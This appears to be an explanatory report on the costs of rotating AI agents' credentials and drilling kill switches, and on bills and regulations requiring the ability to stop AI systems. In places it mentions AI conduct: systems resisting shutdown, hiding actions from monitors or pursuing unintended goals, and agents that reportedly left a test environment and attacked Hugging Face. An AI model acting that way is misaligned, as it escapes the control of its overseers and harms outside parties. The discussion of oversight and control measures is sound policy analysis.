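All the inputs in this example are invented. A company has 200 credentials, and an emergency means replacing 20 of them at once.

If the company rotates by hand every quarter, each replacement takes half an hour, or 400 hours a year in total. An emergency then takes ten hours, because staff already know which programs use each credential. Automation takes 150 hours to build and 30 hours a year to maintain, which averages 80 hours a year over three years. An emergency still takes ten hours. A company that never rotates does no rotation work until an emergency, when each credential takes 30 hours, mostly spent tracing programs and repairing what breaks.

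| Approach | Hours every year | Extra hours in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| No scheduled rotation | 0 | 600 |
| Manual, every quarter | 400 | 10 |
| Automated | 80 | 10 |

If p is the chance of an emergency in a given year, neglect takes 600p hours a year on average and automation takes 80 + 10p. Automation takes less time when:

80 + 10p < 600p, so p > 80/590, or about 14%

For manual rotation, the same calculation gives 400/590, or about 68%. Few organisations would expect an emergency in two years out of three, so quarterly manual rotation of 200 credentials is hard to justify by the labour it saves.

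Automation saves time here because there are many credentials. Each one takes two hours a year to rotate by hand, so spending 80 hours on automation saves time only above 40 credentials. The online shop, with perhaps half a dozen, would spend 12 hours a year rotating them by hand, so automation would be worthwhile only if its payment company or cloud provider offered it ready-made.

The result depends heavily on the 30-hour figure. If the unprepared company had an accurate list of what uses each credential, a replacement might take five hours and the whole emergency 100. Automation would then save labour only if the yearly chance of an emergency were above 89%. A good list could therefore provide much of the benefit for less work, but it is hard to keep accurate without rotating anything, as Cloudflare's four missed credentials showed.

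There is little evidence about the value of p. Akeyless' *Two-Thirds of Enterprises Suspect AI Agents Have Already Accessed Unauthorized Data* (2026) reports that 61% of respondents in the US and UK said their organisations had revoked or rotated agent credentials because of suspected exposure. If those cases built up evenly over two years, the yearly chance was about 38%; if over four years, it was about 21%. Both are high enough to justify automation but too low to justify manual rotation. If the true share is half the reported figure, the yearly chance falls to 17% or 9%, and it becomes doubtful that labour savings alone justify automation. Many of these organisations may also have replaced one key rather than 20.

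### How an outage or breach changes the result

Labour may be the smallest part of the bill. At £50 an hour, automation costs £4,000 a year and manual rotation £20,000, while being prepared saves £29,500 of work in each emergency. Let L be the other losses that preparation avoids in an average emergency. The break-even chance is then:

yearly cost of rotation / (£29,500 + L)

| Other losses avoided per emergency (L) | Automation pays above | Manual rotation pays above |
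|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 68% |
| £10,000 | 10% | 51% |
| £50,000 | 5% | 25% |
| £500,000 | 0.8% | 4% |

Even manual rotation is worth doing when the potential loss is large, but L includes only the part of the loss that rotation would have prevented. Suppose a breach costs £500,000 and rotation would stop it in one emergency out of ten, because thieves usually act before the next replacement. The average loss avoided is then £50,000, and the third row applies. Using the full cost of a breach as L would make rotation look far better than it is.

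Rotation can also cause the outage it is meant to prevent. If L is £50,000 and the yearly chance of an emergency is 10%, automation saves an average of £7,950 a year and costs £4,000, for a net gain of £3,950. That gain would disappear if automation itself caused a £50,000 outage more than about once in 13 years. ITPro, citing SANS, reports that organisations often leave machine credentials alone because they fear breaking service accounts. On these numbers the fear is reasonable, at least for a company that can't test a new key or restore the old one. Making rotation reversible may be a better use of money than rotating more often.

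### Whether drills pay for themselves

The same method works for kill-switch drills, again with invented inputs. A drill on the test copy takes two people three hours each, so it costs £300, and holding 12 a year instead of one adds £3,300. If the switch develops one fault a year, the extra drills cut the average chance that it is broken from 37% to 4%.

Suppose the chance of needing the switch in a given year is 20%. Kiteworks reports that 22% of organisations with AI had revised, rolled back or restricted a deployment over data-security concerns in the previous year, although many of those changes were probably not emergencies. The extra drills would then save, on average, 6.6% (20% × 33%) of the cost of a broken switch each year, so they pay for themselves if that cost is above £50,000. Quarterly drills, which add £900, pay for themselves if it is above about £18,000.

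An agent that pays suppliers could exceed either figure with one wrong transfer. The online shop's support agent, which can refund up to £1,000 a day, would have to run unchecked for weeks to do the same. For the support agent, quarterly drills and a cheap automatic test before each change seem more sensible than a full drill every month. Live drills cost more because they interrupt work. Stopping the 20 agents in the earlier example for an hour would lose £800, which is more than the cost of staff time for a drill on the test copy.

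## What do laws and standards require?

As of early December 2026, none of the rules in the table requires regular drills for an AI agent's kill switch or sets a fixed interval for rotating an agent's credentials. Financial rules come closest. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill function and assess their systems every year, and the payment-card industry requires periodic changes to the passwords that programs use.

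| Rule | Whom it binds | In force? | Ability to stop | Test of the stop | Rotation interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US bill) | Companies with large revenue from very large AI systems | No | Required | Only an audit after a shutdown order | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | Not until December 2027 or later | Required | No periodic test | None |
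| RTS 6 (EU) | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Yes | Required | Yearly self-assessment | None |
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 (US) | Brokers with access to a market | Yes | Automatic limits on orders | Yearly review | None |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | Businesses that handle card data | Yes, through contracts | None | None | Each business sets its own |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody, as it is voluntary | Published January 2026 | Recommended | No set interval | None |

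### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a bill that Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. It covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company comes under the bill if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that includes one.
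- It offers the system to others, for example through an API.
- With its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after, so the thresholds could soon change. The online shop is far too small to be covered, but the company that supplies its model might be covered.

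Within the same 90 days, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring covered companies to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

The sponsors' announcement, Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), adds throttling, or slowing a system down. In the bill itself, throttling is only one of several milder measures that the Secretary must consider requiring, along with disabling a single capability and moving users to an earlier version.

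All these stops act on the model or on access to it. If the shop's supplier shut down the model, the support agent would request no more refunds, but the 40 already in the nightly queue would still go out. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI-security company Guardrail Technologies, raises this problem in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. He supports such a law in principle but says the switch has to cover what an agent can do and which systems it can access. The bill does not cover the credentials an agent holds for other systems.

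### What happens after a shutdown order

After a "covered incident", the Secretary could order a company to act, but would first have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include cases where a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides its actions from a monitoring mechanism or pursues a goal that nobody intended. Unintended conduct also counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.

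The company would carry out the order itself. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to the company's servers. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other forensic review.

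A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

Companies would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a company could report a similar attack long after it ended and still meet the deadline.

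### A required switch that nobody has to test

The audit takes place after an order, and the bill doesn't require companies to test their kill switches beforehand. A company could therefore build its switch in 2027 and first use it in an emergency four years later. The Secretary would also have to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, due three months after the binding rule.

One clause may weaken the incentive to test. A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Companies that test can therefore repair what they find without a penalty, but the clause also protects companies that never test. If an untested switch failed during an emergency order, the company would discover the defect that day and, on a literal reading, have 30 days to fix it. Without the clause, 30 days of noncompliance could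 cost $600 million. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but Congress could remove the doubt by limiting it to defects that companies find before an order arrives.

The bill also exempts companies from reporting anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." This makes sense because companies have less reason to avoid drills if they can study a model that resists shutdown without risking a government order.

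However, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they attacked Hugging Face, an incident that Lieu's office says the bill addresses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would address it, since the attack began in an internal test with an unreleased model. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left, but it does not define "other structured testing". The bill would be clearer if the exclusion ended as soon as a system affected anyone outside the test.

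A rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, avoids part of this problem. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict even a company's internal use of a model if that use "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Secretary could therefore act before any harm occurred, even if the model was not on sale.

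### The Senate bill and the prospects for both

Senator John Kennedy proposed the AI Emergency Button Act in September 2026. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that the bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States. The company, not the government, would decide when to use the switch. In the remarks Anews reports, Kennedy did not mention testing it.

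On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can prevent. Rand Paul, another Republican, objected and suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because another study could cause more delay. The objection blocked unanimous consent but did not defeat the bill. Kennedy's own party may be a bigger obstacle. He told Fox News that he saw "no appetite" for regulation among his Republican colleagues (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026).

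The House bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not pass it by then, a member will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which AI proposals could become law. President Trump said before the elections that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). The accord he signed with AI companies in September is voluntary.

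### The EU AI Act's stop button

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge must be able to interrupt the system through a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The safe state matters for agents because one that stops halfway through a transfer may leave problems that someone has to fix. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, but Article 14 sets no schedule for testing the stop procedure afterwards.

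These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed them. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026, for systems used in the sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices

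Article 14 therefore does not oblige companies to have a kill switch in 2026, although other parts of the Act, including its bans on certain uses of AI, have applied since 2025. Most agents will still fall outside Article 14 after 2027. An agent that answers customers' email and issues refunds for a shop is probably not high-risk, but the same software could be if the shop used it to screen job applicants.

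### Trading rules that go further

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 (RTS 6), have applied to investment firms since January 2018, whether or not their algorithms use AI. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client each order came from, which makes it possible to cancel only the orders from one source.

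Article 9 also requires a yearly self-assessment. The firm's risk managers write a report on its trading systems, controls and emergency plans, and the firm must fix any shortcomings. As part of the assessment, the firm must test its systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. Such a test could have exposed the weakness in Knight Capital's monitoring tool, which fell behind during heavy trading.

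RTS 6 does not require a drill of the kill function. Cancelling unexecuted orders does not undo completed trades, just as revoking the refund key does not reverse a payment already made.

In the United States, SEC Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that have access to a market or give customers access. It requires automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset limits or look like mistakes, but it does not mention a kill switch. Brokers must review how well their controls work at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

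Knight was subject to this rule, but its 2011 review overlooked the risk of its order router malfunctioning. A legal duty to conduct a yearly review may therefore achieve little unless it specifies what to test. A requirement to perform a timed stop and provide results from the outside systems would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone.

### Rules on agents' credentials

PCI DSS is a security standard for businesses that store, process or transmit payment-card data. It is not a law, but card companies and banks enforce it through contracts. Under requirement 8.6.3 of the current version, 4.0.1, businesses must change the passwords of accounts used by programs periodically and whenever they suspect or confirm a compromise. Each business sets the interval through a written risk analysis, which it must review every year.

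This requirement became mandatory on 31 March 2025. A related one, 8.6.2, forbids storing these passwords in scripts, configuration files or source code if a person could also use the account to log in.

The 90-day limit in PCI DSS applies to people's passwords where a password is the only check. Even there, a business can have software continuously assess the risk of each login instead of enforcing the limit. A vendor that cites PCI DSS as requiring 90-day rotation for agents is misreading it.

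If the shop lets its payment company handle all card details, few of its own systems may fall under the standard. But if its support agent used a service account to read stored card data, the shop would have to decide how often to change that account's password and justify the interval. It is less clear whether an API key counts as a password under 8.6.3, though the reasons for replacing it are much the same.

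NIST's work on agent identity is at an earlier stage. The paper by Booth and colleagues proposes a project and asks for comments, so it imposes no duties. NIST's guidance on key lifetimes binds a private company only if a law or contract requires the company to follow it. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that under the proposed Stop Rogue AI Act, NIST would develop ways to discover and control agents. Its guidelines would direct organisations on how to track agents and monitor their actions. Tracking agents in an inventory would help organisations rotate credentials and shut agents down.

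The Singapore government's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (January 2026) recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the access it needs, and preparing ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline. Under the framework, organisations decide how often to rotate credentials or rehearse taking an agent offline.

### The case for and against mandatory tests

Marlin argues that the public should not have to take a company's word that it can stop a system that can act in the world by itself. A law that requires a kill switch but not a test of it still leaves the public relying on the company's word. A yearly test would help, but for software that changes every few weeks, legally requiring a test after each major change would catch more faults.

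Paul objects to broad mandates and asked whether doctors would need to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His concern is reasonable for a rule that covers every AI system, but much less so for the House bill, which has a $500 million threshold. A broad rule could also set lighter duties for systems that only give advice.

Disruption is a more serious problem. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* points out that shutting down a model could interrupt critical services that depend on it. A mandatory live test would carry the same risk unless regulators limited it to a small part of the service. The House bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rule, but it has no provision for an order that proves to be a false alarm.

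The switch can also become a target. Marlin warns that somebody could steal it, forge an order to use it or hold it for ransom, which is a reason to protect the switch and test that protection. In a drill, a person without authority could send a convincing shutdown order to see whether staff act on it. Detailed test results would also help an attacker, so regulators would need to keep them confidential. The House bill already exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws.

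People disagree about who should be able to order a stop. Kennedy would leave the decision to companies, while Lieu and Moran would also let the government order one. Computer Weekly reports that the British Labour MP Alex Sobel has backed an amendment that would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in an emergency. For agents that come as part of purchased software, IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should decide.

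How much approval a stop needs can depend on how much it would affect. The shop's on-call employee should be able to stop its own agent without asking anyone, because a mistaken stop would only leave email unanswered for a few hours. Shutting down a model for all its customers could do far more damage, so it is worth taking a few minutes to verify the order and have a second person approve it. The shop's contract should also let it revoke its agent's credentials without the vendor's consent, so it can stop the agent while others decide what to do about the model.
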